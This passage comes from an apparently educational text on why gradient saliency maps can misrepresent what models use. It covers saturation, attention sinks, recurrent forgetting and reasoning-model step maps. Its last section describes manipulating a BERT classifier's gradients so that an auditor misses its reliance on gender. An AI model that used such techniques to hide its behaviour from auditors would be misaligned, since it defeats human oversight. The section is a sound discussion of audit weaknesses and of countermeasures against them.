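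A stripe along or near the diagonal supports the claim that the model aligns output words with source words. In a translation, the stripe would bend wherever the two languages order their words differently. The stripe alone doesn't prove copying, because a gradient shows that a source word affects the prediction, not that the model would reproduce a different word in its place. One could test for copying by replacing "hate" with "love" in the source and checking whether the output changes to match.

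The stripe also faded towards the end of the sentence. When the model produced "boring", the earlier output words "plot" and "is" scored higher than "boring" in the source. The model still needed the source to produce the right word, despite its lower score, because "The plot is" could equally well continue with "interesting". The earlier output words may have large gradients because they determine that an adjective should follow.

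### Blocks in the maps of reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long series of steps before their answer, and a map of thousands of tokens is too dense to read. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* therefore combines the tokens into blocks for the question, each reasoning step and the final summary, and calls the resulting table a Step-Saliency map.

For each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by the derivative of the next token's loss with respect to that weight, takes the absolute value and averages over the attention heads. It then normalises each row and averages the scores within each pair of blocks. These scores therefore differ from the entries of an ordinary input–output Jacobian. A bright block on the diagonal means that a step's tokens draw mainly on other tokens in the same step, and one off the diagonal means that they draw on another part of the text.

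The paper compared correct and incorrect answers that three reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B, gave to the same problems. In incorrect answers, the early layers concentrated on the current step and its neighbours and put little weight on the question. In the later layers, the influence of the reasoning steps faded faster than in correct answers, and the summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps.

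Bright diagonal blocks are only limited evidence that a model neglects the question. By the later layers, the current step's vectors already contain information from the question, so attention to the current step can pass that information on. Brunner and colleagues found extensive mixing of information across tokens in BERT. The question may also have shaped the text of the earlier steps, and a map computed with that text held fixed omits this influence.

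Step length affects the scores too. Suppose the tokens in a step give half their weight to that step. Averaging over all token pairs gives the diagonal block a score of 0.025 if the step has 20 tokens, but only 0.005 if it has 100. A set of answers with shorter steps would therefore have brighter diagonal blocks even if the models used earlier steps to the same degree. Summing the weights in each row before averaging over rows would avoid this.

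The paper's best evidence that the pattern matters comes from an intervention. In the early layers, it shifted attention towards the question or earlier steps whenever the attention on them fell below a minimum. In the later layers, it added a scaled-down average of the previous step's vectors at the start of each new step. This improved accuracy on mathematics, science and programming problems without retraining, with the largest gains on competition problems that need long chains of reasoning. The result supports the idea that some wrong answers come from making too little use of earlier text, although the added vectors might also help in ways unrelated to the blocks in the map.

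## When the gradient and the model's use of an input disagree

A gradient can be almost zero for an input that controls the output. Consider a predictor that reads two numbers and returns

$$y = \sigma(10\,x_1)\,x_2.$$

The sigmoid function σ is close to 0 for very negative arguments and close to 1 for very positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate that lets x₂ through when x₁ is positive and blocks it when x₁ is negative. With x₂ = 1, changing x₁ from 1 to −1 takes y from about 1 to about 0. A linear estimate from the gradient at x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives a drop of only 0.0009, because the derivative there is 0.00045 for x₁, compared with about 1 for x₂. The diagonal share of this row is 99.95 percent, so the predictor looks as if it ignores everything except its latest input.

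The gate is saturated at x₁ = 1. Its slope is large only around x₁ = 0, where the gate is half open. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the derivative is 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the diagonal share is 17 percent. Averaging the maps of many sequences doesn't help if x₁ is usually far from zero. Saturation can also occur without a switch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output changes by 0.993 between the baseline and the input, while the gradient at the input is only 0.034.

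We can reveal the effect of a saturated input by replacing it with another value it could really take and running the model again, but the new value has to be far enough from the original. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 changes almost nothing, and setting it to zero reveals only half of the effect. Integrated gradients depend similarly on the choice of baseline. They give x₁ a score of 0.07 from a baseline of (0, 0), but credit it with the whole change in the output from a baseline of (−1, 1).

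### Two routes through attention

Attention has the same weakness because a softmax saturates too. Suppose a head gives weight a to one token and 1 − a to another, so its output is a v₁ + (1 − a) v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the tokens' values. The first token can affect the output through its value or through the score from which the softmax computes the weights. The derivative of the output is a with respect to the value and a(1 − a)(v₁ − v₂) with respect to the score. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the derivative for the value rises from 0.5 to 0.99, but the factor a(1 − a) in the derivative for the score falls from 0.25 to 0.0099. The derivative for the score is then almost zero, even though the output still depends on which token the head selects.

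*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives the formula for any number of tokens and extends it to the queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines the scores. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), which relates Jacobians to conscious experience, also notes that concentrated attention blocks gradients through the queries and keys but not through the values.

This matters for induction heads, a common kind of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the text "Mr Patel met Dr Jones. Mr", such a head would predict "Patel".

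In a small numerical version, "Mr" is +1 and "Dr" is −1, while "Patel" is +1 and "Jones" is −1. An earlier layer has added the preceding title to each surname's vector. The head scores each surname as 2.3 times the product of its preceding title and the latest title. The scores are 2.3 for "Patel" and −2.3 for "Jones", the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and the output is 0.98, close to the value for "Patel". The table compares the gradient's predictions with the actual effect of swapping a word, which changes its number by −2.

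| Swap | Slope | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patel" to "Jones" | 0.99 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| First "Mr" to "Dr" | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.98 |
| Last "Mr" to "Dr" | 0.09 | −0.18 | −1.96 |

Swapping the last "Mr" changes the prediction from "Patel" to "Jones". This effect is almost as large as that of swapping the surname itself, but the gradient for "Mr" is less than a tenth of the gradient for the surname. A saliency map of this head would therefore show the copied surname clearly and the matching titles only faintly.

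### Recomputing the softmax

The same problem occurs in the internal components of large models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies activation patching, which replaces one internal quantity, such as an attention head's query, with its value from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. A model can have billions of such quantities, so researchers often estimate all the effects from one gradient calculation. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this estimate ranked many keys and queries low even though they had large effects. In many of these cases the patch changed the attention weights a lot, which suggests that saturation caused the error.

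One remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. In the "Mr Patel" example, it gives the right answer of −1.96 for the last title, because everything after the softmax is linear.

A small gradient on a selection score is sometimes accurate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyses heads that attend to several tokens with equally useful values. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the others, so the output hardly changes, and the small gradient is correct for that token. As with other redundant evidence, we have to change all the tokens together to see that they matter.

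A score can also be tiny because two large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues detect such cases by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. Two of the neurons this method recovered had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

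### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early input passes through every later state. An LSTM multiplies its old memory at each step by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1. After 60 steps, 55 percent of the gradient through the memory remains if the gate is 0.99 at every step, but only 0.2 percent remains if it is 0.9.

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), a year before their time-series benchmark, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested whether saliency maps of LSTMs could highlight early evidence. They took random noise with 100 features at 100 time steps, planted blocks of cells carrying the same kind of class signal as in the benchmark, and scored the overlap between the map and the block from 0 to 1.

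| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap of map and block |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 |

The first two rows have the same overlap, but the map is wrong in only one of them. With the early block, the LSTM did little better than guessing, so it wasn't using the block, and the map correctly left it out. With the middle block, the LSTM classified nearly every example correctly. Since the rest of each example was noise, it must have used the block, but the map highlighted only the last few steps. The overlap score also falls when a map is faint everywhere, so the zeros don't measure how badly the map was misplaced. Accuracy is the simplest check here, because if a model succeeds at a task that requires early evidence, a map that leaves the early steps blank is wrong.

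Ismail and colleagues also used brain scans of people performing different tasks. Removing the 10 percent of features that the LSTM's map ranked highest lowered its accuracy by 2 percent. They also ranked features with the map of a modified LSTM, which reads a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at every step. Removing that map's top features from the standard LSTM's input lowered accuracy by 6 percent, so the standard model relied on features that its own map had missed.

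Each recording ended with a rest period that contained no information useful for the task. More than 70 percent of the LSTM's top-ranked features came from this period, which helps explain why removing them hurt performance so little. Adding an uninformative ending is a good general test for recency bias, because any score it receives reflects its position.

The modified LSTM produced better maps, with overlaps above 0.1 for all three blocks. But it is a different model, and it learned the early-block task, which the standard LSTM had failed to learn, so its map can't explain the standard LSTM.

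### Forgetting and stable memory

A tiny gradient can accompany perfect memory. Compare two recurrences:

$$h(t) = 0.17\,h(t-1) + x(t), \qquad h(t) = \tanh\big(2\,h(t-1) + x(t)\big).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If both states start at zero, x(1) = 1 and all later inputs are zero, the derivative of h(11) with respect to x(1) is about 0.00000002 in both recurrences. Changing x(1) to −1 moves the first recurrence's h(11) by only 0.00000004, so the input has almost no effect on it by then. The same change moves the second recurrence's h(11) from 0.96 to −0.96.

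The second recurrence has two stable states, and the sign of the first input determines which one it settles into. Once it has settled, each step shrinks a small disturbance to about a sixth of its size. This shrinkage keeps the memory stable, but it also removes the gradient. An LSTM that has settled on a class early in a sequence could behave the same way, which may explain the missing middle block.

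A small derivative shows forgetting only if it stays small over the whole range of inputs we care about. Similarly, exact zeros off the diagonal prove nothing unless they hold at every input. In the second recurrence, moving x(1) from 1 to −1 passes through 0, where the slope is 1,024. The decay bound for a state space layer covers a whole range of inputs, so a tiny bound does show that the layer has forgotten.

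### Sensitivity bounds for transformers

A transformer doesn't have to carry an early input through every later state, but its gradients have limits too. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that

$$\|J(t,s)\| \le C\,\big[\bar A_L \cdots \bar A_2\,\bar A_1\big]_{t,s}.$$

Here C is a constant, and each matrix Ā is one layer's attention weights, divided by a normalisation constant, plus an identity matrix for the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices adds up every route from input s to output t. In a three-layer model with five tokens, the first token has 15 routes to the last position, while the last token has only one. The bound therefore depends on a token's position and the attention weights along its routes.

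The theorem treats the attention weights as independent of the input. Barbero and colleagues assume this to keep the formula simple, and say that one could also differentiate the weights. As stated, the bound omits the selection route, as frozen attention does, so it would assign no influence to the titles in the "Mr Patel" example.

The bound's constant, C, can also be very large. If every constant within C is 1, C doubles with each layer and reaches about 17 million after 24 layers. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing positions than for showing that a model no longer uses a particular token.

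A second theorem in the paper does identify a real loss of information. If positional information fades with distance, then repeating the last token of a text changes its final vector by an arbitrarily small amount as the text grows. For example, an attention head that averages 1,999 ones and a final zero returns 0.9995, and repeating the zero lowers this to 0.9990. In bfloat16, a low-precision format that many language models use, numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. Both averages therefore round to 1, and nothing later in the model can recover the difference from that head's output.

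In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two such texts approached the limit of machine precision at around 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that this loss of information affects the last token in particular. Even so, that token often has the brightest entry in its row of the saliency map.

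A wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. When asked for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. A hint that the digit might not be a one helped considerably, so the information was still available in at least some of those cases. A better test is to compare the model's final vectors for two texts that should get different answers, at the precision the model normally uses. If the vectors are identical, the model can't distinguish the texts.

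### Influence that passes through generated text

A prompt can determine the answer even when its entry in the answer's row of the saliency map is zero. Suppose the prompt is the number 3. The model writes double the prompt, 6, then adds one to the number it has just written and answers 7. In the answer's row, the entry for 6 is large and the entry for the prompt is zero. The zero is correct when the rest of the text is held fixed, because changing the prompt to 4 and leaving the 6 in place still produces 7. But if the model starts again from 4, it writes 8 and then answers 9, so the prompt does affect the answer through the number the model writes in between.

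Backpropagation can't trace the prompt's influence through a token the model has chosen. When a model picks the most probable token, a small change to the prompt's embedding usually leaves the choice the same, so the gradient is zero. A larger change can make the model pick a different token. Editing the prompt and regenerating all of the model's output exposes the missing influence. If the model samples its tokens at random, this takes several runs with each prompt, since a single difference could be due to chance.

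Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, estimate such indirect influence without generating new text. They run an ordinary attribution method for every generated token, scoring both the prompt and the earlier output. They replace negative scores with zero and scale each row to sum to 1. The result is a matrix A, in which each entry is the direct influence of one token on a later one. The total influence is

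$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The first term counts direct influence, the second counts influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in time. In the chain from 3 to 6 to 7, each step has a weight of 1, so the prompt's influence on the answer is 1 × 1 = 1.

Correcting for indirect influence can reverse the ranking of prompt sentences. Suppose an answer draws 5 percent of its influence from sentence P, 15 percent from sentence Q and 80 percent from an intermediate result, which in turn draws 90 percent from P and 10 percent from Q. The prompt entries in the answer's row make Q appear three times as important as P. After adding the indirect influence, P has 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 77 percent and Q has 23 percent.

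### What the graph assumes and how much it improves the scores

The calculation assumes that influence passes along linearly and never cancels. Discarding negative scores removes evidence that made a token less likely. Scaling every row to 1 gives each generated token the same amount of influence to pass on, so a word that the model would have written after almost any prompt still passes a full share back to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified model of influence and don't claim that it reproduces the transformer's computation.

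The comparison between the graph and single rows covered four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and five attribution methods. One test used maths questions with irrelevant sentences mixed in and measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the attribution. The graph did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average relative improvement of 40 percent.

Most of that improvement came from methods that replace sentences and measure the effect. With Qwen 3 4B, for example, the score for simple sentence replacement rose from 0.191 to 0.442. Integrated gradients improved by an average of about 4 percent across the four models, whose scores went from 0.551 to 0.635, 0.160 to 0.151, 0.382 to 0.414, and 0.582 to 0.580. The study didn't test plain gradients, so the headline figure is a poor guide to how much a graph would improve an ordinary saliency map.

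The deletion tests were more consistent. Removing the highest-scoring prompt sentences lowered the probability of the original output faster with the graph in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16 percent on the maths questions and 11 percent on the other two data sets. These tests measure only the probability of the original output, so finding out what the model would write instead still requires generating again from a changed prompt.

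Walker and Ewetz also tested whether the scaling was necessary. Without it, influence could multiply along the graph until one generated sentence outweighed everything else. For Qwen 3 8B with sentence replacement, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.241 for single rows, 0.186 for the full method and 0.212 without scaling. But when the base method combined attention with integrated gradients, removing the scaling lowered the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. Whether scaling helps may therefore depend on the attribution method.

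### Slopes that change too quickly

Gradients can also give high scores to inputs that matter little. For example, the function y = x + 0.01 sin(500x) has a slope of 6 at x = 0, mostly because of the tiny sine term, but raising x from 0 to 1 raises y by only about 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a severe form of this problem in deep networks, called gradient shattering, in which the gradient fluctuates rapidly as the input changes.

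We can detect this problem by repeating the calculation at slightly different inputs. In the sine example, averaging the slope over inputs within 0.05 of zero gives 0.97, close to the effect of a larger change. For a language model, we can recompute the map several times, adding a little noise to the embeddings each time, and check whether the same tokens rank highest. If the ranking changes from one run to the next, it is weak evidence of what the model uses.

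### Attention sinks at early tokens

Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A sink can have a high gradient even if its content contributes nothing. Suppose a head gives the first token a fixed weight of 0.9 and converts its input x into the value x − 1. At x = 1, the token adds zero to the head's output, but the gradient of that output with respect to x is still 0.9.

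Liu and colleagues suspect that attention sinks explain the high scores for early numbers in some of their random-walk maps. They found a clearer case in the integrated gradients for the prompt in which "Columbia" influenced the prediction "liberal". At the start of the path, where all the embeddings were close to zero, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. These gradients dominated the total and obscured the influence of "Columbia". *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) links sinks to concentrated gradients during training as well.

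Deleting the first token is a poor check, because the head's attention weight has to go somewhere else, and that alone may change the output. It's better to replace the early words with different ones, which keeps the positions filled. If the scores stay high but the predictions don't change, the scores reflect the position and not the words. The replacement must not create a new sink, which is why Liu and colleagues avoided start-of-text and end-of-text markers when they chose padding tokens for their deletion test.

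Attention sinks can also hide useful inputs. When a head puts nearly all its weight on the first token, its softmax is saturated, so the gradient barely shows which words could redirect its attention. Swapping words and recomputing the attention weights would identify them.

### Steps that lead to no real token

The length of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast the output changes when the embedding moves in the direction that changes the output fastest. But replacing a token can only move the embedding to that of another token, and there may be no token in that direction.

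Suppose a token's embedding is (0, 0), its gradient is (0.1, 5), and the only plausible replacements have embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The gradient's length is about 5, but the predicted effect of either replacement is only 0.1 in size. This gap is likely with real embeddings because they have many dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically about 2 percent of the gradient's length.

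A more relevant score is the dot product of the gradient with the change in embedding when a plausible replacement is swapped in for the current token. HotFlip, a method for finding words that change a classifier's output, uses this first-order estimate to choose replacements. The estimate can still be wrong because replacing a whole token is a large change and the gradient is only reliable for small ones, so the final check is to make the swap and run the model. If the gradient norm is high but every plausible swap has a small effect, the model is sensitive to embedding changes that no plausible swap produces.

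### Gradients that someone has manipulated

A developer can also build a model with deliberately misleading gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this by adding a second, smaller network to a trained text classifier. They trained the second network to give every class nearly the same probability and to have large gradients for chosen words, so it dominated the combined model's gradients but barely affected its predictions. They interleaved the two networks' weights, so the result looked like a single larger BERT model.

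The combined models gave the same answer as the originals on 99 percent of texts for sentiment and 98 percent for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the first word scored highest, and its gradient columns use input times gradient.

| Task | Original, gradient | Manipulated, gradient | Manipulated, SmoothGrad | Manipulated, integrated gradients |
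|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 2.8 |
| Sentence inference | 0.6 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 62.7 | 5.6 |
| Profession from biography | 5.8 | 97.4 | 87.9 | 2.9 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave almost no protection against the attack, so a stable map can still misrepresent how the model uses its input. Differentiating a quantity that depends only on the probabilities doesn't prevent the attack either, because the scores came from the gradient of the loss, which is such a quantity. Maiorca and colleagues' theorem that similar predictors have similar gradients doesn't rule out the attack, because the theorem applies only when both models are smooth.

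Integrated gradients were mostly unaffected, since they depend on how the output changes along a whole path of inputs. But when Wang and colleagues first trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest under integrated gradients in 47.8 percent of texts. The same step raised the figure to only 5.6 percent for sentence inference.

Their last experiment shows how an auditor who relies on gradients might miss a classifier's use of gender. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare. In the original classifier, gendered pronouns had saliency scores 15 percent above the average word's. In a version manipulated so that its gradients highlighted common words such as "the", the pronouns scored 56 percent below average, although the classifier's accuracy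 had barely changed.

Misleading gradients don't affect methods that use only the model's predictions, such as LIME. Other attacks can fool those methods, so Wang and colleagues recommend using several techniques that differ as much as possible. Fine-tuning a suspicious model might remove the manipulation, but it would also change the model, so the auditor wouldn't be sure how to interpret a new map. For the biography classifier, swapping "she" for "he" and comparing the predictions would test for the bias without using gradients.
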